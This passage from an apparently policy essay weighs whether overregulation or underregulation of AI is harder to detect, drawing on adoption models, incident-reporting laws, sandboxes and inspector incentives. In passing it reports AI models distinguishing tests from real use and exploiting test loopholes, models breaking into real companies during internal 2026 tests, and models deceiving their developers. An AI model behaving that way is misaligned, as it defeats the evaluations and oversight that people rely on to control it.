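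Policy mistakes can also become less likely to be corrected over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the early internet as an example of technical decisions that persisted even as risks emerged, and concludes that the chance to shape policy comes early. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) says that the largest effects of a regulation may appear long after it takes effect, because companies adapt to it. If both are right, the evidence about a mistaken rule improves while the chance to correct it shrinks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed.

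The danger may grow in the meantime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where AI is connected to systems such as power grids, a failure can spread from one to the next, so the harm from delay often multiplies. The burdens of stepping in early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying interim test, often only add up. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, the chance of one within five years is 28 percent, compared with 5 percent if it stays at 1 percent. But the harm from a restriction can multiply too, because a rule that stops a product also stops whatever others would have built on it.

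A wholly hidden danger is the extreme case. It does no everyday harm, so d is zero, and it leaves no trace, so μ is close to zero. Then h/(μ + h) is close to 1, so the catastrophe is almost certain to come before the correction, and the expected loss is almost all of K. With the numbers above, underregulation would be the worse error if K exceeded 100. But at a rate of 1 percent a year, the catastrophe takes a century on average, and something else may remove the danger first. If a newer technology has a 5 percent chance each year of replacing the dangerous one, the catastrophe happens in only one case out of six, and the break-even K rises to 600.

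### Learning by using AI

The formulas take the correction rates as given. Two well-known economic models lead to opposite recommendations about what a government should do when its own policy affects how much it learns.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) in response to the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The paper models a single planner who decides how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. Using AI brings a known benefit but may also do harm that outweighs it, and the planner knows only the probability of such harm. If AI is harmful, wider use makes the planner more likely to find out, and full adoption reveals the harm for certain by the end of the first period.

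Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible harm is 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. If the planner could not learn anything, full adoption would pay only when the probability of harm was below one in three. Now let the probability be 40 percent. In the first period, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. By the second period the planner knows the truth, stops if AI is harmful, and continues if it is not, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. The total is +0.34, so even a planner who expects a loss at first should adopt AI fully, because the loss pays for information. This holds up to a probability of 49 percent. (The general formula in Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where these payoffs require a plus, which would put the limit at 90 percent.)

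That result depends on the planner being able to stop. If adoption is irreversible, whatever people adopted in the first period stays in use and keeps doing harm. Working through the model with the same numbers gives the following rates of adoption in the first period:

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
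| 25 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 78 percent |
| 35 percent | 0 | 100 percent | 46 percent |
| 45 percent | 0 | 100 percent | 0 |

Irreversibility makes an optimist more careful, but a moderate pessimist still has a reason to try AI on a limited scale. Gans compares such a trial with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone using the product. Lab learning is no reason to hurry or to wait when adoption is reversible, but a good laboratory is a reason to wait when it is irreversible. In the example, the planner who puts the probability of harm at 25 percent should hold off completely if the laboratory has more than a 56 percent chance of finding the harm during the first period.

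Gans's case for speed also depends on the harm appearing in time. Suppose that full adoption reveals a harmful AI only half the time, because some harms take longer than one period to appear. If the probability of harm is 40 percent, the value of the second period drops from 0.54 to 0.18 and the total from +0.34 to −0.02, so the planner should no longer adopt. For a product like leaded petrol, whose effect on children took half a century to document, rapid adoption would have harmed many people and provided very little early information.

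Gans acknowledges other limits. His planner acts for one country, although countries can learn from one another, and he leaves out the concern that AI will concentrate power. He also suggests that laboratory results are least reliable where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as in schools or on social media. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers from Economic Policy, the journal that published the article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use the product.

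### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that adopting a technology more widely does not speed up learning about its dangers. In their model, many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, meaning that harmful uses emerge. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have switched. Some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back after it strikes. The damage is proportional to the quality of the technology, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands.

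Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, whatever people do in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman call this "no news is good news". The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for damage switch to AI first and the others later, as the remaining risk falls.

In their worked example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, its average arrival time is 20 years, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. Their formula then gives these paths:

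| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6 percent | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 5 percent | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Faster improvement in the technology slows adoption for two reasons. Damage grows faster in the sectors that cannot go back, and most of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

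In this model, companies left alone adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They accept that early adoption might raise the risk, or might help people learn about it, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile. Real adoption has already departed from the paths in the table. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so the advice to wait can now apply only to new systems or riskier uses.

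### Where the information comes from

The formula for underregulation shows why the two models disagree. Suppose a government halves the use of an AI product, which also halves h, the chance of a catastrophe. If people learn about the danger only from use, μ halves too. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the correction, h/(μ + h), stays at 1 in 51, and the government has only postponed the outcome. If people learn from laboratory research or from the passage of time, μ stays at 0.5 while h falls to 0.005, and the catastrophe comes first in only 1 case out of 101. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only to the extent that they keep learning about the danger in the meantime.

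AI fits neither assumption perfectly. In 2026 some of the most important evidence came from tests inside companies before the public had used the models, which supports learning without adoption. But Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Less reliable tests mean that more has to be learned from use, and that people start using a system with less idea of its dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle route in which some systems go through a limited trial before the regulator decides whether to release them.

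Some information about a technology comes only from using it over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model, and observe that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed at a given scale of use. Ten million people using an AI tutor for a month would reveal its factual mistakes, but not what ten years of using it do to a child's ability to learn alone. Launching faster or waiting longer before launch would not provide that evidence.

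Treating a lack of reported harm as a good sign also assumes that harm is detected and reported promptly. A version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper dated 2 June 2026 called the pause proposed in 2023 premature, partly on the grounds that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. By then Claude and Gemini models had already broken into real companies, but the public did not yet know. The known damage was small, so the incidents do not refute the paper's judgement. But people outside the companies were drawing conclusions from a lack of reports that was partly due to slow detection.

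### Four kinds of policy

How clear and early the signals are depends on the policy. A ban in one country stops people there from using a product that is available elsewhere. Compliance duties allow a product but require its maker to test, document or explain it. A licensing system keeps a product off the market until an official or an approved body accepts it. A worldwide halt would stop every country from training more powerful AI models. The entries for a halt are conjecture because nobody has tried one. The others draw on the cases in earlier sections.

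| Policy | Evidence if the policy is needless | Evidence if the policy is needed but missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-country ban | The product works well abroad. Users and journalists see this within days, and economists can measure the loss in a year or two. | Users at home come to harm. They notice within weeks if the harm is quick, and after decades if it is slow. |
| Compliance duties | Companies know their own costs at once. Economists may find missing products after several years and then dispute the cause. | Small harms lie scattered through many files. Someone has to compare the files, which may never happen. |
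| Licensing | Applicants see delays and refusals at once. Nobody records the products for which no company applied. | A bad product reaches the market. Users, doctors or reporters may trace the harm to it within months. |
| Worldwide halt | Companies complain at once, but no country shows what people are missing. | Tests and near misses may give a warning. Otherwise the first clear sign may be a disaster. |

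A ban in one country is probably the easiest restriction to recognise as a mistake. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italians could see from the first day that it still worked in France. Countries without a ban also provide evidence about the danger, which gives each government a reason to let the others go first. Gans notes that when countries can learn from one another in this way, they usually produce too little information. A long ban would help other countries by giving them a comparison. If one country had kept lead out of its petrol from the 1920s, researchers could have compared its children with those elsewhere, and might have found the damage decades earlier.

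*Compliance duties* give only faint signals of either error. Researchers still dispute how many apps were lost because of the GDPR, and discrimination by a hiring program is at least as hard to detect. Most of these duties guard against everyday harm, so K is small and the comparison is between c/λ and d/μ. If people notice both errors about equally slowly, the one with the higher yearly cost is worse, but neither a founder who drops a product nor a rejected applicant can tell which one that is.

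*Licensing* leaves a record of its delays, as drug approval does, and a licensed product that does harm can be identified and traced to its owner. But licensing could also produce a misleading signal. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticises a proposal for licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against government goals. He argues that people will need AI to defend themselves against its misuse, and that a few licensed intermediaries would slow the spread of these defences. If he is right, licensing would let some attacks succeed that better defences would have stopped. The public would probably blame each successful attack on too little regulation and ask for stricter licences, which would make the problem worse.

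Stout gives no estimate of how much slower defences would spread, and licensing could also keep some tools from attackers. He raises the opposite concern too, that assessors might be lenient because the companies they assess would pay them, much as companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. A lenient licence could hide a danger longer than no licence would, because buyers would take the licence as proof that someone had checked.

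*A worldwide halt* would make both errors hard to recognise. If the halt were needless, researchers could only forecast what people were missing. The loss could be very large, and lifting the halt would require many governments to agree, which lowers λ further. People could still use and study existing models, which would help, and a country that broke the agreement might show the others what they were missing. Companies and investors would also have strong reasons to keep raising the subject, so the halt would be harder to forget than a minor duty.

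If a halt were needed and nobody imposed one, μ would depend almost entirely on laboratory evidence and near misses, because a catastrophe might be the only other signal. The decision would therefore rest mainly on what people believed beforehand about K and h. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 is a small-scale example. No government imposed it, so nobody can observe what people would have lost or learned from the delay.

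### The case that overregulation is harder to notice

The strongest argument on this side is that underregulation gets corrected over time and overregulation does not. Under a lax policy, evidence builds up as people use a product, so harm becomes more likely to be noticed. A blocked product produces no evidence, however long the rule is in force. People who remember it move on, and companies stop proposing similar ones. At worst, a disaster eventually ends underregulation, but no comparable event makes the public demand the repeal of a needless rule. On this view λ is far below μ, and c/λ is large even if the yearly cost is modest.

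The argument assumes that the harm from a missing rule comes in amounts that people can trace and survive. It also assumes that either no comparable country allows the product or officials ignore what happens there. And it assumes that companies' complaints have little effect, although the EU and Colorado both changed their AI laws before the disputed duties applied.

Those changes did not show that anyone had noticed an error, but a needless rule does less harm the sooner it is repealed, whatever the reason. Lobbying therefore reduces the expected harm from overregulation even when officials learn nothing, but it also removes useful rules, which makes underregulation more likely. Someone who believes that AI companies have a lot of influence should worry less about needless rules lasting for decades, at least where the companies bear the costs. Established companies would not lobby against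 a needless rule that protects them from new rivals.

### The case that underregulation is harder to notice

The opposite argument is that companies can publicise a rule's cost before it applies, while the people a missing rule would have protected do not know they are at risk. If the danger is rare, slow or concealed, nobody else may know either. A long record without accidents then makes officials more confident, and near misses often add to that confidence. Meanwhile, the systems become more capable and more deeply embedded. In the formula, μ falls while h and K rise.

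People who profit from a missing rule can also slow the discovery that it is missing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action and protect industry interests in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. In both cases the evidence existed, and the delay came later, when officials had to attribute the harm and accept the finding. The authors still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first aim of AI regulation to be finding and studying the risks.

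This argument assumes that much of the harm AI could do is rare, slow or concealed, and that tests and research will not reveal the danger first. If most AI failures resemble those of the sepsis tool, which doctors could see within days, μ is high and the argument loses most of its force.

The argument's main weakness is that it can justify a restriction against any danger someone imagines. A danger that leaves no trace looks the same as no danger, so its invisibility cannot count as evidence for it. Anyone who makes the argument needs a separate reason to think h is above zero, such as a mechanism, an experiment or a near miss. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about h because they show behaviour that could lead to something worse, but we can learn very little about K from the small damage they did.

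## Designing rules whose errors show

Governments can change how quickly mistakes are noticed when they write a rule, though both arguments treat that speed as fixed. The ministry that demands clinical trials for scan-reading software could make hospitals record how long every scan takes, and its neighbour could make suppliers report every faulty update. Either requirement works only if someone receives the records and has to make a decision in response. Governments have made more progress on provisions that reveal harm than on those that reveal lost benefits, and several now require companies to report AI incidents.

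### What companies have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting frameworks and finds that they disagree about what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems, and its Code of Practice sets similar ones for the most capable general-purpose models.

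| | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer and so materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
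| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Tied to the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed |
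| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 10 and 15 days as above, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but the duty behind it has been enforceable since August 2026 |

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the longest part of the delays in 2026. As far as anyone knows, those break-ins injured nobody, so in California only the deception clause could have applied to them.

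The laws also differ in what must happen after a report. An EU authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about a serious incident with a high-risk system. California's emergency office must review each developer's report and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year, but the law doesn't require it to make any particular decision in response.

Sidhu and colleagues found further gaps at every stage. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does this for AI. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. In one analysis of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitors had reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The frameworks also do not specify how to count incidents, so if a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 500 people, its maker could reasonably file one report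 or 500. The European Commission's draft template has separate fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, so officials could calculate the detection lag for every case. It also has a field for the end date, but does not specify whether an incident ends when the company fixes the system or when the harm stops.

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however small. The cost depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a month and ten of those runs are near misses. Its monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless runs. Staff then have about 10,000 alerts to read each month, nine of them real. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need roughly a year to read a month's alerts. A large developer can afford this, but a small one may not be able to, and an agency that received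 the alerts unsorted would probably overlook the nine real ones.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Officials who receive reports still have to decide which ones need action. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for a coordinated response, two for an alert to other countries and three for neither. One of those three involved a user who carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged his violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities. Gomez and colleagues excluded the case because AI had not caused the violence, but reporting systems exist to prevent the kind of failure alleged here, in which a warning is not passed on.

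One analysis found that existing laws are likely to miss several kinds of danger. Most reporting triggers in SB 53 and the AI Act require harm that has already happened. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, but it cannot see what that person does next. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it is usually too late to prevent it. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Suppose an AI-assisted attack does a million dollars of damage on the first day and the total doubles daily. The damage would pass a billion dollars after ten days, and only then would the 15-day reporting period begin.

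Gomez and colleagues propose that three events should trigger an immediate response even if no one has been harmed: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Such triggers cover only listed dangers and will produce false alarms. They also depend on reports from developers, who are often the only people able to see the danger and have the least reason to report it.

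Other harms are too small or too continuous to count as incidents. At its peak, the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of people who had not consented at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single picture might never meet a threshold, so Gomez and colleagues would assess incidents with the same cause together, as EU financial regulation already requires for computer failures. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In such cases nobody can name the day an incident began. Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach used by banks, which accept that some fraud will occur and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance.

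Suppose monitors flag an average of 100 conversations a day in which a user seems to be in crisis, and chance moves the number up or down by about 10. If an update to the model raises the average to 110, no single day will stand out. But over 30 days the total rises from 3,000 to 3,300, while chance would move it by only about 55. An agency that received monthly totals could therefore detect the change and ask the company to withdraw the update. However, if the chatbot was already harming people when the company began to count, that harm would be included in the baseline of 100 cases a day, and the totals would not reveal it as long as it stayed constant.

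In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model, arguing from evidence that the model does not, for example, help amateurs attack computer networks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

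Ortega's scheme uses the developer's own assumptions to identify events that would show the developer was wrong, which is close to what Collingridge meant by monitoring. A developer that had claimed its agents could not reach the internet would have had to report the first one that did, before it harmed anybody. The scheme covers only publicly released models, while the break-ins of 2026 mostly came from tests inside companies. Ortega notes that the same document could cover internal use. Companies would also have a reason to write claims so vague that no event could contradict them.

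### Counting incidents as epidemiologists count cases

Reports about many incidents should show whether a danger is growing, but raw counts can mislead in several ways. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose correcting them as health agencies correct counts of disease. With invented figures for one kind of AI product, the first two corrections work like this:

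| | Previous quarter | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported so far | 20 | 12 |
| Share of incidents that people have usually reported by now | 100 percent | 40 percent |
| Estimated incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Uses of the product | 1 million | 3 million |
| Estimated incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 |

Before any correction, the reports suggest that the problem shrank by 40 percent. After correction for late reports, the estimate is that incidents rose by half, but that the risk per use fell by half. A third correction allows for publicity. If a scandal has made journalists look for such incidents, they will have reported a larger share than usual, and the estimate of 30 is too high.

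Experts would then place the danger in one of six phases, ranging from no evidence that it has occurred, through rapid expansion without effective controls, to rare incidents that controls keep in check. Each phase goes with different measures, such as monitoring in early phases and compulsory reports or audits in later ones, so the classification would help officials decide which measures to take.

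Abraham and colleagues tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and the distance their cars have driven. Their database of media reports contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. People reported these incidents 170 days late on average, and 57 percent of the months had no recorded incidents. Nobody knows how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham's team estimated use from the popularity of the software on GitHub. They concluded that neither their statistical pipeline nor similar ones could determine the risk without expert judgement.

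Experts can mislead the public too. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post on deepfake fraud, a Guardian headline presented the post's conclusion as a study's finding. The method also needs multiple incidents, so a one-time disaster would go straight from the first phase to catastrophe.

### Records that expose a needless rule

Incident reports cannot reveal overregulation, because a product that nobody sells has no incidents. The ministry would need other records, and it has to arrange most of them before its trial requirement starts.

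| Measure | What to record | Who should receive it | What it helps decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Waiting times, deaths and products on sale before the rule | National statistics office | How much has changed since the rule began | Companies react before the measurement starts |
| Phased start | The same figures with and without the rule | Independent researchers | Whether to extend the rule | Companies give up the product everywhere |
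| Log of refused and withdrawn products | Product, date, reason and test results | An audit office separate from the regulator | Which refusals to reconsider | Nobody logs products for which no company applied |
| Review date | A measure and a threshold fixed in advance | The legislature | Whether to keep, change or drop the rule | The measure leaves out the rule's benefits or its costs |

A baseline has to be measured before a rule is announced, because companies respond to the announcement. The GDPR became law two years before it applied, and a count that began when it applied would have missed any developer who abandoned an app in the meantime. A baseline alone also can't show that the rule caused a change, since new scanners or a shortage of radiologists could be the reason.

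The comparison group that makes difference-in-differences possible does not have to be another country. Suppose the ministry has 40 hospital regions, and introduces its trial requirement in 20 of them, chosen by lot, three years before the rest. The change in waiting times varies between regions by about 10 minutes for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chance would then typically produce a gap of about

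10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 minutes

between the two groups, so an effect of 8 minutes would stand out. If the ministry had only four regions, the typical gap would be 10 minutes, and it could not recognise the same effect.

Mexico's government used this method in 1998 for Progresa, which paid poor families if their children went to school. It chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start first, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. The comparison gave researchers clear evidence that the payments worked, and supporters often credit this evidence with helping the programme survive a change of government in 2000.

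Rules on AI are harder to introduce in this way. The founder of the queue program could sell it in the 20 unaffected regions, but she knows that the requirement will reach them in three years and may decide that three years of sales do not justify the investment. The regions without the rule would then lose the program too, and the comparison would show no loss. A phased start reveals more if the ministry promises to extend the rule only when the results support it. But if the rule is useful, patients in the waiting regions go without protection in the meantime, and a government facing a severe danger would be right to reject a phased start.

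Starting with large companies is easier to justify, because they usually affect more people and can better afford compliance. But companies can choose to stay below a size limit. In France, where a number of duties begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. Large and small companies also differ in other ways, so researchers learn most by comparing those just above the limit with those just below it.

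A log of refusals would have helped in the long argument about the FDA. The agency kept its refusal letters confidential until 2025, when it began publishing them, while the European Medicines Agency has long published information about refused and withdrawn applications. With a log of the ministry's refusals, an auditor could check after three years how the refused programs had performed in countries that allowed them. If 20 went on sale abroad and 15 worked well, the ministry would have reason to review its standard. The 15 may be the best of the refused programs, however, since companies are less likely to launch their weakest ones elsewhere.

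A review date gives someone an occasion to ask whether a rule is needed. A needless rule with a correction rate of 0.1 per year lasts ten years on average. If the legislature instead reviews it every three years and recognises the mistake 60 percent of the time, the rule lasts 3 / 0.6 = 5 years on average, which halves the expected loss. But if each review also had a 20 percent chance of abolishing a useful rule, useful rules would last only 15 years on average, so a careless review can do more damage than no review.

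The legislature should therefore choose the deciding measure before anyone knows the result. If a review gives no figures for costs and benefits, as was apparently the case with the European Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act, supporters and critics can go on disagreeing as before. The ministry might commit to withdrawing the trial requirement if stroke patients in the first 20 regions wait at least five minutes longer than the baseline and the comparison predict, and if the trials have not stopped any program that proved faulty abroad.

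Rules against rare disasters need a different kind of measure, because a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the rules work. The legislature could judge them by near misses or by the results of tests designed to break the safeguards, much as ozone measurements made it possible to judge the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Each measure so far can reveal only one of the two errors. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a scheme that can reveal either. The regulator decides whether a company may release an AI product to everyone or must first try it on a limited number of people. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Britain's financial regulator has run trials like these, known as a "sandbox", for new financial products since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted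 the approach.

In an example of the model, a million people could use a program, and each would gain 10 from it. The regulator believes that each user would cause either 4 or 24 in harm to society, with equal probability. The average harm is 14, so an immediate release would lose 4 per user on average. If n people try the program, the chance of learning which figure is correct is √(n/500,000). Half the time the harm turns out to be 4, and releasing the program then gains 6 for each of a million users, so learning the correct figure is worth 3 million on average.

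| People in the trial | Expected cost of the trial | Chance of learning the truth | Expected value of what the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 10 percent | 300,000 |
| 281,250 | 1.1 million | 75 percent | 2.25 million |
| 500,000 | 2 million | 100 percent | 3 million |

The third row gives the largest gain, about 1.1 million. The first few thousand users provide far more information than later ones, so in this model it is never best to refuse a product without a trial if the trial has some chance of showing that the product is worth releasing. Similarly, in the apple-tasting model it is best to taste a small number of apples even if they look bad.

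Economists usually prefer to make companies pay for the harm they do and leave the decision to them. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that expects 9 of harm per user would expect to keep a profit of 1 per user after paying for the damage, so it would release the program to everyone at once. Charging it in advance for the harm the regulator expects would prevent the full release, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial because it overestimates the chance of good news. Correcting the charge requires knowing what the developer believes, and developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

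The scheme is optimal only by the regulator's estimate of the risk. A regulator who is too pessimistic about a program will choose too small a trial and may reject a good program based on the result, so the scheme reduces overregulation without eliminating it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a company can reverse an early release, but it cannot do so once it has published a model's weights. Their model allows long-run harm to differ from what the trial shows, but no trial of ordinary length would have caught the harm from leaded petrol. They also warn that dominant companies may influence the regulator, that the harms are difficult to measure and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

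### Paying inspectors to look

People who check AI companies need a reason to look carefully. *Both eyes open* models private inspectors whom the government licenses and AI companies must hire. Being careful costs an inspector 1 and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while being careless costs nothing and never catches one. The government cannot tell in advance which inspectors are careful, but companies can, and many behave safely only when their inspector is careful.

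If the government pays inspectors only for results, at 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, they learn to be careless. Companies behave when the inspector is careful, so a careful inspector catches nothing and loses 1. Once inspectors are careless, companies become unsafe again, but no violations come to light, and the record would look the same as that of a safe industry. The government can instead pay every inspector 1.2 and take the money back if it finds an unsafe company that the inspector missed. A careful inspector then earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing.

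| | Careful inspector, paid per catch | Careful inspector, paid unless a company slips through | Careless inspector, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies behave only if the inspector is careful | −1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Companies are always unsafe | −0.28 | −0.57 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, inspectors take care where this changes what companies do and give up where it does not. In the model, companies ignore careful inspection mainly when taking risks makes them much faster, and some of those risks are small enough that society would benefit from the speed too. If the government raises the payment above about 2.8, careful inspection becomes worthwhile for inspectors even there, so they catch more unsafe companies but also slow down some that would be better left alone. In the simulations, a government inspectorate with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour but caused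 far more overregulation, because it kept inspecting where there was no need. Where AI could do great harm to people outside the company, overregulation matters less and larger payments make sense.

These results come from a simulation with invented payoffs, and no government has tried the scheme for AI. The better payment also depends on the government discovering what inspectors missed, so the government needs its own monitors. If they miss the same failures as the inspectors, the government will keep rewarding carelessness. *Both eyes open* also raises the question of whether a government would learn how well such a market works in time to change course.

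### Rules whose first purpose is evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments must choose between acting too early and waiting too long. Casper and colleagues think part of it disappears if governments separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information.

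Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules whose errors can be noticed. Developers would register their most capable models with the government, have outsiders assess the risks, and report regularly on how people use the models and what effects they have. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals. When Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025, only the EU had enacted incident reporting, and none had given courts the power to compare documents.

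Critics object that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that it costs far less than a substantive rule and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for a handful of developers with billions of dollars, but much less so for the founder with her queue program, because a process she cannot afford would stop her just as a ban would. Critics also object that the information would lead to stricter rules later, and Casper and colleagues reply that officials would adopt those rules only if the evidence persuaded them.

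That reply holds only if the evidence is balanced. Casper and colleagues themselves describe how it can be biased in the industry's favour. Microsoft never published a report on the erratic behaviour of its early Bing chatbot, and researchers study easily measured harms more than subtle ones. Process rules would correct some of this, but they could introduce the opposite bias. Reports on how people use a model might record some benefits, but none of the 15 goals would lead to a record of a product that a company gave up. An official who read only these records would see much more evidence for new restrictions than against them. The log of refusals and the baseline would supply some of the missing evidence, and a government could require both in the same law.

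Reports can also make careful companies look bad. If two companies each have 20 near misses, and one finds 15 while the other finds 3, the public will probably think the first is five times as dangerous. Aviation reduces this problem by investigating near misses to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, expect companies to take more care when a court can read their documents. They point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in a lawsuit, so they would make the documents compulsory. That can work for a risk assessment, whose absence is easy to notice, but it works less well for a near miss that only one engineer saw, because nobody else knows that a report is missing.
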